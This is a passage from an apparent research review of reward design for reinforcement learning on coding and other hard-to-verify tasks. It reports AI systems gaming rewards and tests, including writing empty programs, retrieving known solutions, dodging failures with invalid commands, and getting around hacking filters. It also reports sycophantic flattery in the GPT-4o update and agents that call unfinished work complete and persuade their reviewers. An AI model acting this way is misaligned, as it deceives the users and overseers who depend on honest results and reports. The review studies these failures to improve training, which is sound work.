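Training on tests alone made the queries more often correct and almost always insecure. The two smaller models also lost most of their security, so the result was probably not an accident of one run, though the test set had only 85 tasks. On a second security dataset, the share of the seven-billion-parameter model's outputs that were secure fell much less, from 39.0% to 34.8%. Pasting a user's input straight into a query may be an easy way to get the right answer, and the tests did not penalise it. Adding the analyser removed the problem with almost no loss of correctness.

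The analyser is also a poor reward without the tests. In early experiments with the quality reward alone, the policy learned to write empty programs or only comments, in which an analyser finds no defects. Training the smallest model on the same reward made its programs 99.8% clean on the programming problems, but the share of correct programs fell from 19.7% to 4.4%.

These results are good evidence that a policy can learn to satisfy an analyser and still solve the task. They are much weaker evidence of maintainability, because the analyser that supplied the reward also measured the results. MyPy can check whether a function declares its types, but not whether the function is needed. The programs were also short, typically about 150 tokens.

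A policy could easily pass MyPy's checks by declaring everything as "Any", a type that is compatible with all others and so switches off most of the checking. Complexity scores have a similar weakness. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, which is the number of decision points plus one, so a function with twelve decisions scores 13. If the policy splits it into four functions with three decisions each, each one scores 4 and passes a limit of ten. The split may make the code easier to read if it follows the structure of the problem, but the scores are just as good when it doesn't and a reader has to follow the same twelve decisions across four places.

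Kadam tested whether the gains from such a reward extend to other measures of quality. He trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed the tests and in which static analysers found no problems. He then compared them with the untrained models, letting each model write four programs and selecting one using the public tests and the analysers. The trained models did better only on the number of problems the analysers found. They had no clear advantage in code complexity, in a judge's score for readability and maintainability, or in security tests. The training runs were light and lasted a few days at most, so longer runs might improve more.

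Yet on ordinary code, the number of complaints was a good guide to quality. Kadam's own ratings of 440 programs had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of complaints from the analysers. An engineer at his company who rated most of the same programs agreed with him only moderately, but other engineers' ratings also tracked the judge's scores. The number of complaints seems to have been a good guide until it was optimised. Similarly, some judges agree with people on ordinary answers, but policies trained on their scores turn out poor.

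### Predicting whether a patch works

A learned reward model can replace the tests or add to them. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one that takes as input the full record of an agent's work on an issue, including every command and its output, and outputs yes or no for whether the agent resolved it. The probabilities of the two answers give a soft score like the one Su and colleagues used for exam answers. They trained the model on agents' attempts at real and synthetic issues, using test results as labels.

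Early in the project, the researchers compared two reward models that were about equally good at choosing the best of several attempts, raising the agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, the first led to steady improvement, while training with the second collapsed. The second model was worse on two other measures. Its AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt gets a higher score than a random failed one, was 0.095 lower. Its calibration error was also about three times as large. In a well-calibrated model, attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed about 90% of the time.

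This is further evidence against choosing a training grader by how well it picks one answer, because reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts. The experiment doesn't show which of the two weaknesses caused the collapse, but poor ranking is more likely because the researchers used GSPO, a relative of GRPO in which a uniform error in the scores also cancels out.

For the final experiment they added the model's score to the test result:

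reward = 1 + score, if the patch passes the tests

reward = score, if it fails them

reward = score − 0.5, if the agent doesn't finish

A patch that passes can never get less than one that fails, so the model's opinion cannot overrule the tests. It can separate patches that the tests treat alike. If eight patches all fail, tests alone teach the policy nothing, but the hybrid reward still favours those that came closest in the model's estimate. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents solved after training:

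| Benchmark | Tests and SWE-RM | SWE-RM alone | Tests alone | Poorly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.8 | – | 51.8 | – |
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Terminal Bench | 32.5 | 31.3 | 30.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks out of 500, which could partly be chance, but the hybrid reward also came first on the other four benchmarks. SWE-RM alone did about as well there as the tests alone. That is useful for projects without a working test suite, although building the reward model still required many attempts labelled by other projects' tests.

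However, SWE-RM does not extend the reward to maintainability. It learned to predict test results, so when all eight patches pass, it gives the highest scores to those that most resemble successful attempts. A patch that is hard to maintain should still score well if similar patches usually pass.

The policy might also learn to raise the score without improving the patch. Because the model scores the whole record, an agent could run a few easy tests of its own, print the passing results and finish with a confident summary. The tests in the hybrid reward limit how much this can help, but among patches with the same result on those tests, it would be enough to earn a higher reward.

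### Rubrics for code

A rubric can cover qualities that tests don't measure, such as those maintainers cited when rejecting patches. Neither of the two main attempts to use rubrics for software agents included reinforcement learning.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards: Rubric-Based GRM for Reinforced Fine-Tuning SWE Agents*, used a rubric to choose examples for the agent to imitate. (Tang and colleagues' paper on likelihood rewards has the same main title.) At each turn, the agent proposed three or five possible actions, such as opening a file or running a command. A judge scored them on four equally weighted criteria:

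- following a recommended workflow, which includes reproducing the bug and running tests
- gaining useful information
- planning from what the agent had already learned
- avoiding errors and loops

At each turn, a judge picked the best of several possible actions, and the agent carried it out. The researchers kept an attempt only if the final patch passed the tests, and they fine-tuned a model with 36 billion parameters on 500 such attempts. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 28.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning on attempts selected by tests alone raised this to 36.6%. When the judge also chose among three actions at each turn of the training attempts, the model reached 39.3%, and with five actions it reached 42.6%. The fine-tuned agents also made fewer avoidable errors and needed fewer turns.

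It is unclear how much of this gain came from the rubric. The judge could see the patch that had fixed the issue, so it could steer the agent towards the right file regardless of the criteria, and the main comparison does not separate the two effects. A second experiment shows that a judge can improve an agent that solves more tasks than the judge does. The judge could solve 43% of the tasks itself, but its choices helped an agent improve from 48.0% to 50.6%. Fine-tuning on tests alone left the same agent at 46.8%.

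All four criteria assess how the agent works rather than its final code. In reinforcement learning, which the paper leaves to future work, a policy could get credit for reproducing the bug by writing scripts that don't reproduce it. The policy in the paper had little opportunity to do this because the researchers selected the examples once and never trained it against the judge's scores.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to judging the code itself. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the project and writes a rubric for the issue. The criteria cover whether the edits are small and local, whether the patch does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening the tests, and whether it should run without problems. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and GPT-5 scores the patch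 with the same kind of weighted sum as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. GPT-5 sees only the issue, the rubric and the patch, so the agent that wrote the patch has less scope to persuade it through its reasoning.

The researchers had two models write 16 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified and used several methods to choose one. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests:

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
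|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge's estimate without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Hidden tests (the upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric worked best, but this comparison does not measure maintainability. A rubric that preferred a well-designed patch to a clumsy one would gain nothing if both passed the tests, and it would lose if the well-designed patch failed one. In a separate analysis of patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 classed 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classed the other 46% as of little use, for instance because they insisted on one particular fix. Rubrics therefore seem to find some real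 faults that tests miss, but they also produce nearly as many poor objections as useful ones. GPT-5 had also applied the rubrics, so engineers might divide the objections differently.

Choosing the best of 16 patches also optimises only weakly against a rubric. By the formula that Gao and colleagues used, it moves the policy about 1.8 units of KL divergence from its starting point, and training can move it much further. A policy trained on these rubrics might exploit the criteria that reward small, local edits. Sometimes the right repair is to reorganise the faulty code, but adding a special case next to it changes fewer lines. A judge might give such a patch a high score for being small, but fifty of them would make the project much harder to understand.

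### Code that someone has to change later

None of these experiments followed the code beyond its first evaluation, so none shows that a reward made software easier to maintain months later. Kadam's review suggests that this gap in evaluation is widespread. Of the 124 training studies it covers, only 15 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured maintainability more directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* by having agents build on existing code. They took real issues from four benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions involved. An agent rewrote the missing functions, and the researchers kept only versions that passed the existing tests. The same agent then tried to fix the original issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human version.

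Agents usually did worse on code written by agents than on code written by humans. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fixed 46.3% of the issues when it started from human code and 38.6% when it started from its own. GLM 4.7 dropped from 45.2% to 32.0%, while GPT-5 did about equally well on both. In the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, the attempt on human code succeeded 64.3% of the time. The average loss was 8.2 points for refactoring and 4.1 for fixing bugs.

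Patel and colleagues compared the two versions on the usual measures of code quality: cyclomatic complexity, a related score that penalises nesting, the volume of code and the number of lines. None of these differences in the first version predicted which attempt would succeed. Success was predicted by changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, such as returning a default value where the human version would have reported an error. If the agent's version contained such a change, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. All the factors together explained only a small part of the results. Still, the failure of complexity scores to predict success is a serious problem for rewards that use them, since a policy could improve its scores without making the next change any easier.

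A developer could turn this experiment into a reward by having another agent make a second change to each patch and checking whether that change passes its tests. This would reward code that others can build on. But the signal would be weak, and every reward would need another full agent run. Suppose the second agent succeeds 50% of the time on good code and 45% on poor code. The advantage gap from the theory of noisy rewards is then 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, compared with 2 for a perfect grader at the same success rate, so the training signal would be about a twentieth as strong. The policy might also learn to write code that suits that agent rather than a human maintainer.

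Software also usually goes through more than two steps of development. As agents repeatedly extended their own programs in *SlopCodeBench* (2026), the code became more verbose and its structure decayed. Better prompts reduced the initial decay in structure by up to 62.3%, but the code still got worse with each extension. A reward that scores only the first version could likewise improve the initial code without preventing later decay.

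Records from real projects are the most direct evidence about later maintenance, but they are hard to turn into a reward. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers change AI-written files less often than human-written ones, and by smaller amounts. This could mean that the files are good, that developers avoid touching the code because they find it hard to understand, or that nobody uses it. Rewarding a policy for code that received few later changes would therefore give a high score to code that people were afraid to touch.

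## Value functions and rewards for intermediate steps

A reward that depends on how easily people can change code later may arrive months after the agent wrote the code. Even a reward given as soon as the agent finishes covers the whole run, which may contain hundreds of actions. Many fuzzy tasks involve runs this long. For these tasks, a developer needs both an accurate reward and a way to work out which actions led to it.

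### One reward for 200 actions

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to fix a bug. Its 12th action opens the file that contains the fault, its 90th edits the wrong function, and the patch fails the tests. If two of the eight runs in the group pass, GRPO gives every action in this run an advantage of −0.58, including the one that found the right file. In a run that passes, every action gets +1.73, including any mistakes the agent later fixed.

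Over enough runs, useful actions do get a higher average advantage. Suppose runs that open the right file early pass 30% of the time, compared with 25% overall. The average advantage of that action is (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about 0.12, where 0.433 is the standard deviation of the reward. In any single run, though, the advantage is +1.73 if the run passes and −0.58 if it fails. About 85 runs containing the action are needed before its average advantage is as large as the typical random error.

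A value function, which estimates the final reward part-way through, can speed this up. In the failed run, its estimates might change as follows:

| Moment | Estimated chance of passing | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | – |
| After action 12 (opens the right file) | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| After action 90 (edits the wrong function) | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| After the tests fail | 0 | −0.15 |

The usual way to turn these changes into credit is

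credit for an action = its own change + λ × the next change + λ² × the one after that + …

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. With λ = 0, action 12 gets +0.20 even though the run failed. With λ = 1, the later changes count fully, and the credit becomes the final reward minus the estimate just before the action, which is −0.25 for action 12. A low λ gives more precise credit if the estimates are good, while a high λ relies more on the actual result.

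### Learning to predict the reward

To train a value function without labeling individual actions, a developer collects finished runs, cuts each one off at many points, and trains a model to predict the final reward from each partial record.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a value function for a Tencent agent that works in a Linux terminal, sometimes for 300 turns or more. The value function is a second copy of the agent's 122-billion-parameter network, with an output layer that returns one number instead of the next token. They measured its quality by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant, and negative for worse ones. When the value function had no prior training, its explained variance started at −33.6 and stayed negative for about half of the run. When it was first trained on about 14,600 tasks, its explained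 variance soon levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

Better predictions alone did not produce a better agent. In exploratory runs with a smaller model, changing the learning rates raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues then turned to the data and the reward. Many tasks were too hard to solve completely, so a pass-or-fail reward gave most attempts zero, and they replaced it with the number of passed checks divided by 20. With the new reward, the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. In an earlier run with pass-or-fail rewards, the score had risen from 43.8% to 47.2%. The two runs used different tasks and starting models, so the new reward may account for only part of the difference.

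They also set λ to 1, so an action that found the right file in a failed run could still get negative credit. A lower λ needs a value function that can tell good actions from bad ones. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested whether ordinary value functions can do this. Liu, Kai and colleagues paused an agent at various points, sampled several possible next actions, and continued from each one several times to see how well it turned out. On simulated household tasks and online shopping, the value function ranked actions near the end of a run fairly well, but its ranking was close to chance for decisions far from the end, where a developer most needs help. This supports DeepSeek's doubts about value models for long reasoning.

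Liu and colleagues added a second output that predicts whether the task will eventually succeed, and gave actions extra credit for raising that prediction. They weighted the extra credit by how reliable the predictions had been. If 25% of runs succeed, for example, always predicting 0.25 has an average squared error of 0.1875. A predictor with an error of 0.15 improves on that by 20%, and the method multiplies this 20% by the explained variance to get the weight. In most settings, the method beat those it was compared with, by up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate.

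Another option is to estimate the value directly by finishing the task several times from the same point and averaging the results. *ProAct* (2026) proposes this because learned value functions give noisy estimates on long tasks and often destabilise training. The method suits quick games better than software tasks, where each continuation could require another hundred actions and a test run.

### Grading the steps themselves

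A step-level reward model, often called a process reward model, grades the step itself, for example by judging whether a line of algebra follows from the one before. It might approve a valid line that doesn't help solve the problem, while a value function lowers its estimate of future reward. In software, reproducing a bug before editing the code is good practice, so a step-level model might reward it even if the run later fails.

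A value function can learn from final rewards alone, whereas a step-level reward model needs someone to decide what makes a step good. Some developers avoid this by labelling each step according to how often continuations from it succeed, but the model then learns something close to a value function.

Rewarding steps separately also creates an incentive to add more of them. If every valid line gets a reward of 0.1, a ten-line proof padded with trivial lines to 40 gets four times the reward. Rewarding each step by the change in a value function's estimate avoids this, because over a whole run the changes always add up to the final reward minus the first estimate.

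The best-known early work, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), used human labels for the individual steps of model-written solutions to math problems. A reward model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. The researchers used this reward model to choose among finished solutions but did not train the policy against it.

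Two years later, *DeepSeek-R1* listed step-level reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Learned step-level reward models are also prone to reward hacking.

### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and founder of Safe Superintelligence, defended value functions in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He said that a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without playing out the game. Likewise, a model that finds an approach unpromising after a thousand steps could immediately learn not to try it in similar situations. When Patel raised DeepSeek's objection that value functions may be too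 hard to learn, Sutskever called this a lack of faith in deep learning.

Later in the interview, he said that training without a value function can achieve everything that training with one can, "just more slowly", and that the more fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people.

Sutskever also used "value function" more broadly, to include a person's own sense of how well they are doing. He said that a teenager learning to drive has no external teacher scoring each turn but can tell right away how well it is going. He suspects that evolution built part of this sense into human emotions, and described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. Such a sense would be very useful for fuzzy tasks because it includes a standard of what is good, whereas a value function in reinforcement learning has to get its standard from the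 reward. Sutskever said he had ideas about how to give machines a more human-like sense but could not discuss them freely.

### A rubric for how the agent works

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as a process reward model that gives feedback on intermediate steps, but during reinforcement learning the model scores each run only once, after it ends. A language model writes a rubric for each issue, covering which files and functions should matter, what kind of edit to expect, whether the agent works in an orderly way, and how many steps are reasonable. The reward model learned from pairs of runs in which one passed the tests and the other failed, or in which a judge preferred one run's process.

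The reward combines its score s, between 0 and 1, with the test result:

reward = (1 − γ) × s, if the patch fails the tests

reward = γ + (1 − γ) × s, if it passes them

With γ = 0.7, failed runs earn between 0 and 0.3 and successful ones between 0.7 and 1. As with SWE-RM's hybrid reward, a failed run can't earn more than a successful one, whatever its rubric score. But when all eight runs pass, GRPO's rescaling cancels γ, and the rubric score alone determines which runs are reinforced.

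The table gives the percentage of issues in SWE-bench Verified that the agents solved:

| Method | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.8 | 59.2 |
| Trained on tests alone | 36.2 | 61.1 |
| Trained on tests and rubric | 38.9 | 63.5 |
| The same, choosing among several complete runs | 40.2 | 69.9 |
| The same, choosing each action by rubric score | 40.7 | 71.2 |

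Adding the rubric raised the score by 2.4 to 2.7 points over tests alone, or about 12 to 14 issues, and the agents used about 10% fewer tokens. But every action in a run still got the same advantage, so the result supports using a more detailed final reward and provides little evidence about step-level credit.

Han and colleagues did score individual steps after training the agent. At each step, the agent proposed several actions and took the one the reward model scored highest. For the larger model, this solved slightly more issues than choosing among complete runs, and took 36.5 minutes per issue instead of 63.8. So the reward model's scores can identify promising steps to some extent, but a policy trained against those scores might learn to exploit them.

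### Predicting the result after 40 turns

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) replaced the final reward in training with a prediction of it. They stopped each run after 40 turns, and a judge scored the unfinished work against a rubric for that task. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rubrics by comparing earlier runs whose test results were known. The researchers kept a new rubric only if it ranked those runs more accurately than the previous one, then adjusted its weights to improve the ranking further. They discarded any group of runs if the judge saw no real difference between them.

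They divided SWE-bench Verified in three different ways into 250 training tasks, 50 for choosing the best version of the policy, and 200 for testing. The policy was Qwen3.5-9B:

| Reward | Issues solved, average of three splits |
|---|---|
| No training | 44.5% |
| Test results, training on whole runs | 49.7% |
| Test results, training on the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| Predicted result after 40 turns | 51.6% |

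The lead of 1.9 points is small, and the reported error margins of about one point don't include variation between training runs. The saving in tokens is clearer, since early prediction used 52.7% fewer than training on whole runs for the same number of training steps. That figure counts the judge's tokens but not the preparation of the rubrics. Early prediction also produced a usable signal more often. With test results, 34.3% of groups provided no training signal because every run got the same reward, whereas only 9.9% of groups were discarded with the judge.

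The predictions agreed only moderately with the tests. When two runs had different results, the rubric ranked the better one higher 60.9% of the time. But part of the disagreement is unavoidable. If one unfinished run has a 60% chance of passing and another has a 40% chance, then when only one of them passes, it will be the stronger one only 69% of the time. Yao and colleagues also show that random errors shrink as training averages over more groups. With 16 groups per update, as in their setup, random errors fall to a quarter of their size in a single group, but errors that always push the policy in the same direction don't shrink.

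Early scores also helped choose among runs. When the agent extended only its most promising attempts, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 67.6% of the issues, compared with 63.4% for the best method that scored complete runs. Agents rarely abandoned a wrong idea about the cause of a bug, which made failure easier to predict early.

### When the final reward is wrong

Early prediction still depended on verified results. In preliminary experiments by Yao and colleagues, rubrics that a weaker model wrote without verified results did not work as well as training on tests. Their final rubrics also reflected what the tests measured. Of the 1,891 criteria, 48.2% concerned writing the code, 29.0% checking it and 22.5% exploring the problem. Only 0.3% concerned risks that don't affect whether the code works.

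An accurate value function can make a flawed reward more harmful. Suppose an agent hides a bug behind error handling, which raises the reward and lowers the true success rate by as much as padding did in the earlier example. At that action, a value function that accurately predicts the flawed reward raises its estimate from 0.41 to 0.63 and gives a credit of +0.22. A value function for true success would lower its estimate from 0.3 to 0.1 and give −0.20. Without a value function, the credit would be spread over all 200 actions, and training would take longer to single out the one that raised the reward.

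The terminal agent's reward had a flaw of this kind. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues found that a reward that counted passed checks could encourage the agent to prolong its runs, and the number of turns grew out of control. A value function trained on that reward would correctly predict that continuing leads to more reward. To limit such problems, they removed tasks with weak checks and monitored run length, neither of which involves the value function.

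Liu and colleagues' reliability weight would not catch the problem either, because it compares predictions with the recorded result. If a judge consistently approved code with hidden bugs, a value function that predicted those approvals would count as reliable. None of these experiments used a value function trained on a judge's verdicts about a fuzzy quality, so it is unknown how much faster a policy would learn to exploit the judge.

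A value function could be more useful if maintainers' decisions to merge or reject patches supplied the final reward. Those decisions are scarce and take a lot of effort to obtain, so it would help to learn more from each one, for instance by tracing a rejection back to the step where the model copied a long function.

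## What deployed systems show

Maintainers' decisions are scarce, but a popular product collects millions of reactions from its users. Some companies have turned those reactions into rewards, and their reports are among the few public descriptions of training on fuzzy rewards at full scale. For most released models, outsiders can only observe the behaviour and guess which rewards produced it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

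On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

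According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals in training, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

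OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the rewards are

honest answer: 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer gets a higher reward than the honest one once w is above 0.4. If w starts at 0.25, a change that raises it to 0.35 still leaves the honest answer with the higher reward, but a second change of the same size raises it to 0.45, and training then favours flattery. Each change would look harmless if a developer tested it alone. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that the changes had looked beneficial individually but may have led to flattery when combined.

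OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new model with those of other users, and people seemed to like the new model. But such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could not reveal that those ratings had become a poor guide to quality. The same problem arises when one language model both supplies the training reward and grades the results.

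Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

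OpenAI's sycophantic update is the clearest public case of a reward for a fuzzy quality going wrong in a major product, but the company's account of the thumbs-up signal's role is an informed judgement rather than an experimental result. OpenAI gave no figures for the rise in flattery and did not report retraining the model without the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

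In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it scored responses that mentioned goblins or other creatures like them higher than similar responses that didn't. The policy learned to mention them, and OpenAI then fine-tuned newer models on its outputs, so they picked up the habit too. The reward model's preference resembles the bonuses that Wang and colleagues planted in their judge, but it was unintended.

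### Training on programmers' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reports better results from training on what its users do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

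0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The update rule requires user reactions to the current policy's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect the data for the next step. The release and data collection together take 1.5 to 2 hours. Data is plentiful because the product handles more than 400 million requests a day.

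The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had previously accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, but reject 49 instead of 70. This is a useful improvement because unwanted suggestions are distracting. However, Jain does not describe a randomised comparison between the two models, and the acceptance rate does not measure the quality of the accepted code.

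*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training Composer, Cursor's agent for longer tasks, on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Most evidence from deployed systems lacks such a comparison group. But the first two gains are small, and Cursor published no error margins. Those two measures also reflect users' reactions, much as the reward does.

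Composer's policy also learned to avoid bad rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded examples containing such commands, so they could not lower the policy's reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Tab's reward of zero for showing nothing was a similar neutral outcome, but Cursor chose it deliberately because showing nothing is often right, whereas in Composer the neutral outcome let the policy avoid difficult work.

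The other exploit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the policy learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often good behaviour, but nothing in the reward limited it, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues also mention models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score.

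One argument for having real people supply the reward is that cheating becomes harder to get away with. A policy that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but users trying to get work done will complain, and each complaint helps the company repair the reward. This is plausible for broken commands and missing edits, but the check failed for GPT-4o, where people who tried the flattering model gave it good ratings.

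The difference is probably how soon users can tell that something is wrong. A programmer often finds out within minutes whether an edit works, while someone who receives bad personal advice may like the answer and discover the harm much later. Maintainability problems also tend to appear late. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so an edit that a user keeps can raise the reward long before anyone has to modify the code. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but more informative, because users will be judging a complete result.

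### Released models that game tests

Ordinary RLVR for code rewards models for passing tests, and evaluators have often caught released models gaming those tests. The models look up the expected answers, write code that works only for the tested cases, or interfere with the tests. METR found a different problem: maintainers rejected many patches for poor quality even though the patches passed the tests.

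METR reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking, and tested whether instructions would stop them. No instruction came close to doing so. In the results that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with an instruction not to cheat, 70% with an instruction not to reward hack, and 95% with an instruction to use methods the task's designer had probably intended. All the published rates are multiples of 5%, so METR may have made only about 20 attempts per prompt, and chance could explain the differences between prompts.

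Rogero also collects later figures from METR, Cursor and Transluce, a research organisation that examined transcripts of people using coding agents. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cites another figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The figure concerns impossible tasks, where a model can appear to succeed only by cheating.

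| Evaluator | Model and setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, early version of a set of coding tasks called MirrorCode | Tried to hack in about 80% of attempts |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible tasks, with clear instructions not to hack | Hacked in about 20% |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | Retrieved a known solution in 63% of successes |
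| Transluce, August 2026 | Coding agents in real use | Severe overselling or evasion of oversight in nearly 2% |

Each of these percentages measures something different, so they do not form a trend. Cursor's figure covers only successful attempts, which another language model classified as retrieval or not. If the same share applied to a model that passed 80% of SWE-bench Pro, that model would have solved only about 30% of the tasks without retrieving an answer. Pass rates like the one in OpenAI's audit of the benchmark may therefore greatly overstate programming ability.

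It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which uses impossible tasks, found the same pattern except in Claude models, while *SpecBench*, which uses long coding tasks, found less hacking among more capable models. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Another benchmark in the review found that models that behaved well on standard tasks could start hacking on harder versions. A fixed set of tasks gets easier for models as they improve, so a falling rate of hacking on those tasks does not show that a newer model would behave better on work near the limit of its ability.

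Even a reliable rate of cheating would not show which reward caused it. Developers rarely disclose their rewards, and outsiders have no copy of the same model trained with a different reward to compare. A model might have learned to cheat from weak tests, a lenient judge, or both. Rogero does cite some evidence from training. Alibaba's Qwen team tracked SWE-bench Verified scores with and without a filter that blocked hacking. When the team blocked certain actions, the agents tried to get around the restriction with other commands.

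Many published cases also attract attention because they are striking. In March 2026, Anthropic described two successful and sixteen failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answers to a web-browsing benchmark. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. These cases are good evidence of what models can do under pressure to score well, but they do not show how often ordinary training produces this behaviour, because training runs in which nothing went wrong are seldom reported publicly.

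### Overselling work that is hard to check

Greenblatt's essay describes a less dramatic failure that is closer to the problem of fuzzy tasks. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very difficult projects where agents worked for long periods without supervision. He found that the agents often stopped early, reported unfinished work as complete, and played down problems. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work outside ordinary software engineering, and where a program could not easily check the result.

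In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so that it could be interrupted at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model did not add the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, it answered that it had not.

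Having another copy of the model review the work helped, but not reliably. The worker's description of its own work sometimes persuaded the reviewer, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers' assessments could also correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Greenblatt estimates that tailoring the reviews and prompts to the problem resolved about 80% of one part of it and 50% of another. If a judge used in training were as easy to persuade, it would reward poor work that was described well.

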